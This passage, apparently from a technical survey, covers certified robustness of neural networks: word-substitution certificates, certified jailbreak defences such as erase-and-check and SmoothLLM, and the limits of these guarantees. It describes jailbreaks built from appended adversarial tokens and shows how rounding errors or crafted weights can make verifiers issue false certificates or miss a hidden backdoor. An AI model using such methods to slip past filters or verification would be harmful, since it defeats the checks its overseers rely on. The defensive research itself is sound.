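Camera movement is harder, because nearby objects shift more than distant ones. The MetaRoom benchmark in the verification competition uses indoor scenes stored as dense point clouds, from which a program computes the view at each camera position. Its designers recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel during a small move and gave these ranges to the verifiers as a box. Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition gives typical sizes of 0.00001 metres for a shift and 0.00025 degrees for a turn. A robot moving at one metre per second travels 0.00001 metres in ten microseconds, and covering one centimetre would take 500 such certificates end to end.

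### Word substitutions

Text has no natural ε, because words do not change by small amounts. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed an attacker to replace every word of a text with one from a list of similar words. Each list holds up to eight of the word's neighbours in a set of word vectors that places opposites far apart. A language model then removes substitutes that make the sentence implausible. The median IMDB film review has 10^31 permitted versions.

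Interval bound propagation (IBP) can cover all permitted word substitutions at once. The network represents each word by a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the verifier computes the smallest box that contains the vectors of all permitted substitutes. If "good" were (1, 3), "fine" (2, 1) and "great" (3, 4), the box would be [1, 3] × [1, 4]. The box also contains points that match no word, so the bound can be loose. Jia and colleagues reduced this looseness by training a layer that rearranges the word vectors before the verifier computes the boxes. Without that layer, certified accuracy stayed at or below 52.2% on their development set.

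The table gives results on 1,000 test reviews for a convolutional network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The attack is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes and combines candidate texts.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random substitutions added to the data | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified (IBP) | 75.0% | 74.2% |

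Certified training narrowed the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy to less than one percentage point, but clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

A simpler defence, treating all similar words as the same word, would make substitutions harmless but would also merge words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues found that linking each word to its neighbours, and those to their own neighbours, puts 19,122 of 50,000 words into a single group that includes both "excellent" and "terrible".

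*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) extends the idea to single characters. It encloses the permitted versions of a text in a simplex, a convex set with those versions at its corners, and applies IBP. In both cases, the proof covers any combination of the listed substitutions, but not inserted words, deleted words or general rewording.

These results also depend on shallow networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that IBP gives no usable bound for BERT, a deep language model, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth. Using a different method, the paper reports a certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB.

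The safeNLP benchmark was also meant to cover rewording. Its designers changed characters and words in each sentence, used a language model to rephrase it, and drew the smallest box around the lists of numbers for all the versions. This box is only certain to contain the versions they generated, whereas the box in the work of Jia and colleagues contains every permitted text by construction.

### Harmful prompts

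A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content it would normally refuse to. Some jailbreaks add a string of meaningless tokens to a harmful request. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed a defence called erase-and-check, whose proof needs no bounds on the network. To defend against up to d tokens added at the end of a prompt, it removes one token from the end, then two, and so on up to d. A filter classifies the full prompt and each shortened version as harmful or safe, and the defence rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them as harmful.

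One of the shortened versions is the attacker's original request without the added tokens. If the filter flags that request, erase-and-check must reject the attacked prompt too, whatever the added tokens are. The certified detection rate is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on ordinary harmful prompts. The filter's rate was 92% on 520 prompts when the filter was the language model Llama 2. With DistilBERT, a smaller model that Kumar and colleagues had trained on other prompts from the same collection, it was 100% on 120 prompts.

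The same argument works for tokens inserted anywhere, but the number of versions grows quickly. A 20-token prompt in which up to six tokens may have been added has seven versions to check if the added tokens are all at the end, and 60,460 if they can be anywhere. With DistilBERT, checking a prompt for scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds for up to two tokens and 28 seconds for up to six. Each extra version also adds a chance of rejecting a harmless prompt by mistake. For suffixes, the defence still accepted at least 97% of safe prompts with either filter.

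The proof covers attackers who only add tokens. If the attacker rewords or translates the request, erasing tokens does not recover the original. The proof also covers only requests that the filter recognises, and with Llama 2 the filter missed 8% of the requests it should have caught.

Other defences allow for changes to tokens or characters. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, randomly remove parts of the prompt many times and combine the results, much as randomized smoothing does with noise. This gives a guarantee for a limited number of changed tokens. On Llama 3, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this was measured against particular attacks and is not a certified rate.

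SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, changes characters at random and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this rarely holds in practice, because the success rate of real attacks declines gradually as more characters change. The paper replaces the assumption with a probability estimated from known attacks. This guarantee is more realistic, but it applies to a new attack only if that attack behaves like the known ones.

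### Large certificates for wrong labels

An attacker who can make changes that are large in norm can also obtain a certificate for a wrong answer. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) tested classifiers protected by randomized smoothing, using image changes that were large in norm but smooth and hard to notice. For every image on which the classifier did not abstain, the attack found an altered version that received a wrong label. The table compares average certified ℓ2 radii.

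| Dataset | Noise σ | Original images | Altered images, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels had larger certified radii than the original images at every noise level. On ImageNet, their radii were clearly smaller at the two higher noise levels, although Ghiasi and colleagues write that they were larger on average throughout. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

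Altered images can also receive a wrong label and a certificate when the certificate comes from bound propagation. On eight CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, this happened to an average of 32.7% of the altered images. Only 28.8% of the original images received the right label and a certificate.

A certificate can be valid even when the prediction is wrong. The example network has a margin of −1.5 at (3, 0), so it chooses the rival class there, and it keeps that decision for every ℓ∞ radius below 1.5, the same limit as at (0, 0). If the first class is correct at both points, the network's decision at (3, 0) is wrong but as stable as its correct decision at (0, 0).

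The two certificates do limit how small the attacker's change can be. When a network assigns different classes to two inputs with certified radii r1 and r2, the two balls cannot overlap, so the inputs are at least r1 + r2 apart. In the example, the points are exactly 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 apart. Ghiasi and colleagues show an ImageNet picture with a certified radius of 0.13 whose altered version has a radius of 0.24, so the change must have an ℓ2 length of at least 0.37. An attacker restricted to smaller changes could not produce this result, but it is possible when the change only has to go unnoticed.

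### Changes that should alter the label

Enlarging the certified set to cover more attacks may bring in images that belong to another class. MNIST pixels range from 0 to 1. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey image, so no classifier can be robust on two digits of different classes. At 0.4, an attacker can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and brighten the black background to 0.4.

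In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested how people label digits that have been altered to resemble another class. A program altered 100 test digits at each of two radii, and one of the researchers altered 50 by hand. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of people agreed on a new one. At radius 0.3, the label changed for 21% of the program's images and 26% of the handmade ones. At radius 0.4, it changed for 37% and 88%. For unaltered digits, people agreed unanimously on 98 of 100.

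Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the program's images for that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. It agreed with people on 12% of the handmade images. The proof was correct, but its definition of a right answer was the original label, even where people no longer saw that digit.

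Adversarial training has the same effect. On the program's radius-0.3 images that had changed people's answers, an ordinary network's labels matched people's answers 33% of the time, while those of a network trained on PGD attacks at that radius never did. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse on these images than an ordinary network. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training data reduced this disadvantage but did not remove it.

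A distance measure that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the classification task. This is because anyone with such a measure and one labelled example of each class could classify every image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

How much this matters depends on the dataset and the radius. On CIFAR-10, raters in a study by Bartoldson and colleagues found that some images change class within the standard radius of 8/255. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of ℓ2 length 19, far larger than the certified radii of up to 3 in the previous section, but a much smaller change can cover up a small object.

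### Certified but wrong decisions

Certified accuracy counts only correct decisions, but a deployed system has no true labels to check against, so a certificate can cover a wrong decision. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that assigns every input the same class with 75% of the vote. Under randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5, it has a certified radius of 0.34 at every input, even though its answers are useless.

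Users need to know how often a certified decision is correct. The usual tables do not report this, but a worst-case estimate can be calculated from them. The AD-CERT network for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 misclassifies 20.79% of clean images and has a certified accuracy of 65.08%. If every wrong decision had a certificate, 76% of the certified decisions would be correct. The corresponding figure for radius 8/255 is 44%. The true figures are probably higher, because networks tend to have smaller margins when they are wrong, but no theorem guarantees this.

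Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness may provide "security theater", the appearance of protection without much actual protection. A certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of decision and does not show whether the input has been altered. Terms such as "guarantee" and "certified defence" may lead a company to believe that it does and to see no need for other safeguards. Certificates can also help an attacker, because they show where not to search. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses them to find adversarial examples that change the input less. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

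They also consider the replies that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement, and that researchers currently write for specialists and can leave wider communication until later. They answer that people without technical training will also make decisions about these systems, and that a false sense of security could draw effort away from better protection.

The logical part of their argument is sound, as the results of Ghiasi and colleagues confirm, but it matters less when there is a real limit on the attacker. Suppose an attacker can move an input by less than ε, and a system accepts only inputs with a certified radius of at least ε. The original input then lies inside the certified ball around the received input, so both get the same decision. The system can't detect whether an attack took place, but any such attack left the answer unchanged. Cullen and colleagues accept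 that the decision stays constant in this case, but point out that it may still be wrong.

Whether certificates improve security depends on whether something outside the network enforces the limit on how much an input can be changed. Someone who uploads an image file, for example, can change it as much as they like. The claim that certificates make companies careless has less support. Cullen and colleagues draw an analogy with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what published data can reveal about one person, which companies can also use as advertising. The analogy makes the risk plausible but doesn't show how common it is. Hiding certificates helps only against attackers who don't have the network's weights, because anyone who has them can run the verifier.

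### Attacks on other parts of the system

A certificate covers changes made to an input after training. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with training, for example by adding poisoned data, so that the network misbehaves whenever an input contains a chosen trigger. A verifier can correctly certify an ordinary image at 8/255 even though a bright sticker in one corner would trigger the backdoor, because the sticker changes some pixels by much more than 8/255.

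Data can also shift without an attacker. If a new camera produces darker pictures, the owner can certify each new picture, but the accuracies measured on the old test set no longer apply. One competition benchmark addresses a narrow version of this problem by connecting a generative model, which produces sheared versions of a digit, to an MNIST classifier. The verifier must bound both together. A proof covers every image that the generative model can produce from a small region of its internal settings, so it covers real sheared digits only as far as the model reproduces them.

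In model theft, an attacker sends inputs to the network and uses its outputs to extract information about the model. The attack can use only ordinary inputs and correct outputs, so a proof that decisions stay the same when inputs are perturbed gives no protection against it.

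## When the certificate itself is wrong

The attacks in the previous section leave the certificate valid, but a certificate can also be false. Most of the proofs described so far apply to networks that compute with real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so they round almost every result. Verifiers can also have bugs. Either problem can lead a verifier to certify an input even though the network, as it actually runs, assigns another class to some point in the perturbation set.

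### Rounding in the network and in the verifier

The common format float32 keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100 million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 8 apart, so the order of a calculation can change its result:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Both results would be 1 with real numbers. In float32, 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000, so the added 1 is lost. A neuron may add up hundreds of products in an order that depends on the software and the processor, so the same weights can give slightly different scores on different machines.

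This can invalidate a certificate for the example network, whose decision at (0, 0) holds for every ℓ∞ radius below 1.5. Let x1 = 1.5 − 2^−23, the largest float32 number below 1.5, and x2 = 0.75. The true margin is 2^−23, or about 1.2 × 10^−7. In float32, x1 + x2 rounds up to 2.25. If the computer adds the terms of the margin in the order of the formula, it gets exactly 0, which is a tie. If it starts with 1.5 + ReLU(x1) instead, a second rounding error cancels the first and the result is correct. The certificate for radius 1.5 − 2^−23 therefore holds in real arithmetic but fails on a machine that uses the formula's order.

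Rounding can also cause errors in the verifier's arithmetic. If the true lower bound on a margin is −10^−9 and rounding raises it to 10^−9, the verifier wrongly issues a certificate. Exact arithmetic in the verifier prevents this error but does not affect rounding in the network.

### Attacks on complete verifiers

Complete verifiers are especially vulnerable to numerical error because their bounds are exact and leave no slack. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, on two small PGD-trained networks. They started with test images that MIPVerify certified and darkened each one until the certificate was about to fail. They then used the solver to find a point in the perturbation set where the margin was almost zero. From there, they made random changes of at most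 2 × 10^−7 per pixel at a time, looking for a point that the network misclassified when run.

Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from MNIST and 32 from CIFAR-10 on five implementations of convolution, and found false certificates in 82 of the 320 cases. A fast algorithm with larger rounding errors than the others accounted for 32 of the 82. They chose the images to be borderline, so these results do not show how often certificates for ordinary test images are false. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose for such close cases. Jia and Rinard had to build a special network to make CROWN issue a false certificate.

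An attacker who designs the network can fool a verifier without relying on borderline inputs. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network with one input between 0 and 1 that assigns part of this range to each of two classes. They ran MIPVerify with three solvers on 8,500 versions of the network, and every time it reported that the whole range belonged to one class. Rounding in the solver had removed a term, as in the sum above, so the verifier missed an entire region of the other class.

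The weights in this network were conspicuously large, but a disguised version with more ordinary weights still misled all three solvers in more than 90% of cases. Zombori and colleagues also used the method to hide a backdoor in an MNIST network, and the verifier did not detect the backdoor. Very small changes to the weights stop this attack, but the researchers expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

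### Attacks at the edge of the certified radius

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, attacked unaltered test images by searching just inside the certified ℓ2 radius. Computers also round when measuring the length of a change, so the paper uses two threat models. In the weak model, the rounded length of a successful attack must be within the certified radius. In the strong model, a guaranteed upper bound on the true length must be within the radius. The success rate should be zero in both, apart from the small failure probability of randomized smoothing.

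| Classifier and certificate | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, exact formula | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits, exact formula | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Small MNIST network, β-CROWN | 2.6% | not tested |
| Small MNIST network, mixed-integer solver | 15.83% | not tested |
| Small MNIST network, randomized smoothing | up to 21.11% | not tested |

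For a linear classifier, the certified radius is the input's exact distance from the decision boundary. Jin and colleagues suggest that rounding makes the computed radius too large about half the time, which would explain why the rate levels off near 50%.

The network results are less informative about everyday use. For β-CROWN and the mixed-integer solver, the researchers first found an adversarial example, then used the verifier to try to certify a radius equal to the example's distance from the original image. Such borderline cases will rarely arise when a user fixes the radius in advance, but they will arise regularly in a system that reports the largest radius it can certify for each input.

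The 21.11% rate for randomized smoothing comes from a test with σ = 7 noise, on pixels between 0 and 1, and only 100 samples per vote. With 10,000 samples the rate fell to 4.79%, and at σ = 1 it was 0.05%. The attack tried 1,000 points per image and each vote is random, so sampling error probably explains much of the higher rate.

Subtracting a small constant from every certified radius does not reliably correct the error, because its size depends on the number of inputs and the size of the numbers. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers whose computed radius was wrong by as much as 1,000.

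### Whether loose bounds absorb rounding

A Lipschitz certificate requires the margin to exceed Kε, where K limits how fast the margin can change. K is usually much too large, which might leave enough slack to cover rounding. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested this on a certifier from Tobler and colleagues. The certifier computes with exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network.

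The first search was for false certificates at any radius, on three normally trained float32 networks. It moved from a test image towards the decision boundary, looking for a certified point and another point very close to it that the network classified differently. It stopped after finding 30 such pairs for each network. The certified radii were about 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6, far smaller than any perturbation of practical interest. They depend on the number format, and in float16, which keeps only 11 binary digits, they were about 4 × 10^−4 to 9 × 10^−3.

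Murray then checked the certified test images at each dataset's standard radius: 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. For each image, Murray used a PGD attack to search for another valid 8-bit image within the radius that the network classified differently. The attack found none on the normally trained networks. It could have missed some, but rounding errors in these networks are tiny and most images pass the certificate by a wide margin.

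The result changed when an adversary could set the weights. Murray altered the networks in a way that barely affected their real-number behaviour but made rounding errors about a million times larger. Clean accuracy on MNIST fell from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 MNIST test images at the standard radius, and the attack refuted 24 of these certificates (0.25%). It refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) on Fashion MNIST and 370 (7.9%) on CIFAR-10, and all three counts are lower bounds on the number of false certificates.

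### A separate bound on rounding

Rounding can change a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. A network computed in floating point therefore has no Lipschitz constant, and increasing K cannot fix the method. Murray keeps K for the network in exact real arithmetic and separately bounds how far rounding can move the margin.

Let m̂ be the margin that the computer calculates and m the real-number margin. Let E_centre bound their difference at the original input x, and let E_ball bound it everywhere in the perturbation set. For any point x′ in the set,

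m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ball

m(x′) ≥ m(x) − Kε

m(x) ≥ m̂(x) − E_centre

Together, these inequalities show that the decision holds in floating point if

m̂(x) − Kε − E_centre − E_ball > 0.

In the example network, K = 3 is a valid constant and the margin at (0, 0) is 1.5. At ℓ2 radius 0.4, this leaves 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3 for the two rounding terms. In float32 they are far smaller than 0.3, so the certificate is still valid.

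In a deeper network, the method computes the rounding terms layer by layer. Each layer can multiply the incoming error by about its spectral norm, and it adds new error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. The method also checks that no number can grow too large for the format, because the error formulas would not apply after an overflow.

The resulting certifier rejected every false certificate the searches had found, and it certified nothing at the standard radii on the altered networks. The table shows how much it reduces certified accuracy on normally trained networks. EMNIST contains handwritten characters and HIGGS contains particle-physics data. For the last column, the certifier also runs the network in the more precise float64 format and uses measurements from that run to tighten the rounding terms.

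| Network | Rounding ignored | Rounding bounded | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| HIGGS | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from its much longer inputs and smaller certified radius. The rounding terms grow with the length of the input, while Kε grows only with the radius. On CIFAR-10 the rounding terms are on average slightly larger than Kε, and on the 62-class EMNIST network they are about 8% of it. Network size does not explain the loss, because the EMNIST network has the same architecture and loses less than a point.

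Certifying an input takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. Bounding the rounding error does not reduce certified accuracy in float64, but in float16 the method certifies no inputs.

### Errors in the software

Ordinary bugs can also produce false certificates. In the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues counted results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. SobolBox had 55, NeuralSAT had 5, CORA had 2 and the other four tools had none. SobolBox samples inputs, and its developer describes its claims of robustness as "high-confidence but unsound", so its total is not evidence of a bug.

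These counts depend on what qualifies as a counterexample. The organisers found that the same input could violate a property on one machine but not on another, because of rounding. They therefore also scored the competition with a tolerance of 10^−6, which let them accept more counterexamples.

| Tool | Errors, no tolerance | Errors, tolerance 10^−6 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
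| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

Each tool lost exactly as many proofs as it gained errors, so the additional errors were all claims of robustness. Some of these claims may be correct, because a tolerance can also accept as a counterexample an input that comes within 10^−6 of violating the property without violating it. Without a tolerance, however, the organisers may reject a violation that occurred on the tool's own hardware. α,β-CROWN had no errors under either rule.

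Comparing tools reveals a false proof only if one of them finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks avoid this problem because their designers know the answers in advance. In SoundnessBench, every instance has a counterexample that standard attacks are unlikely to find, so a verifier that claims robustness probably has a bug. SAT ReLU, the 3-SAT benchmark mentioned earlier, has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, so it can expose both false proofs and false counterexamples. But both benchmarks use simple networks with standard layers, so a verifier that passes them could still have a bug in how it handles attention, for example.

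### Remedies and their assumptions

Outward rounding protects against rounding errors in the verifier's arithmetic. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so it would represent 1/3 by the two floating-point numbers on either side of it. Outward rounding reduced the success rate of Jin and colleagues' attack on random linear classifiers to zero. However, if the verifier assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, outward rounding doesn't account for rounding errors in the network's calculations.

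Some tools also account for those errors. PyRAT's developers describe their tool as sound for floating-point arithmetic. ERAN, the software that includes DeepZ and DeepPoly, adds a rounding term for each operation, but these terms can accumulate until little can be certified. Murray tested ERAN's GPU version of DeepPoly on the CIFAR-10 network, using ℓ∞ boxes that fit inside the ℓ2 balls. Certified accuracy was 41.26% with rounding ignored and 0.02% in the tool's float32 mode. A modified version that deliberately undercounted the rounding reached 3.00%.

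Such guarantees depend on the deployed network rounding as the analysis assumes. Jia and Rinard point out that a faster convolution algorithm or a lower-precision processor can invalidate them, and they recommend specifying which implementations each such verifier covers.

With proof certificates, a user would have to trust less software. The verifier writes out its proof, and a separate, simpler program checks it. For the example network, the proof could list the four cases from the branch-and-bound section with a linear lower bound for each. The checker would confirm that the cases cover the box and that every bound is valid and positive, without repeating the search. Kaulen and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. The user would still have to trust the checker and the translation of the network into formulas. A proof about real numbers would also not account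 for rounding in the network.

Formally verifying the certifier, as Tobler and colleagues did, rules out bugs in the verified code. The altered networks show that this is not enough when the proof assumes that the network computes with real numbers. Murray removed that assumption from the theory and checked the new theorems in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier that uses them is an unverified Python program of about 2,000 lines. The theorems also assume that the computer rounds each operation separately to the nearest number, which some specialised hardware does not do.

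Developers can also remove rounding errors from the network itself. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and neuron outputs to multiples of fixed step sizes, so that the computer can correct small errors by rounding to the nearest permitted value. The proof then matches the running network exactly, but developers have to train the network with these restrictions. Binarised networks, which restrict weights, neuron outputs or both to 1 and −1, are an extreme example.

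### Honest developers and untrusted suppliers

For a developer who trained the network and runs it in float32, rounding is a minor concern. On normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, and uncertainty about the right perturbation set is far larger than that. A bug in the verifier is a more serious risk because it can affect any image. The developer can reduce this risk by running the verifier on SoundnessBench, attacking certified inputs, and checking a sample of certificates with a second tool. Rounding matters more if the network runs in float16, where false certificates appeared at radii up to 9 × 10^−3, about 3% of the standard MNIST radius.

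Someone who certifies a network from another party cannot assume that rounding errors are small. The supplier may have chosen the weights to exploit them, and neither clean accuracy nor a real-number certificate would reveal this. The certifying party therefore needs a certifier that bounds the network's rounding errors, and should count a refusal to certify against the network. They must also specify the software, hardware and number format the network will run on. Murray cites earlier work on backdoors that activate only under a particular order of addition or a particular precision, so a network could pass on the test machine and still have an active backdoor on the customer's.
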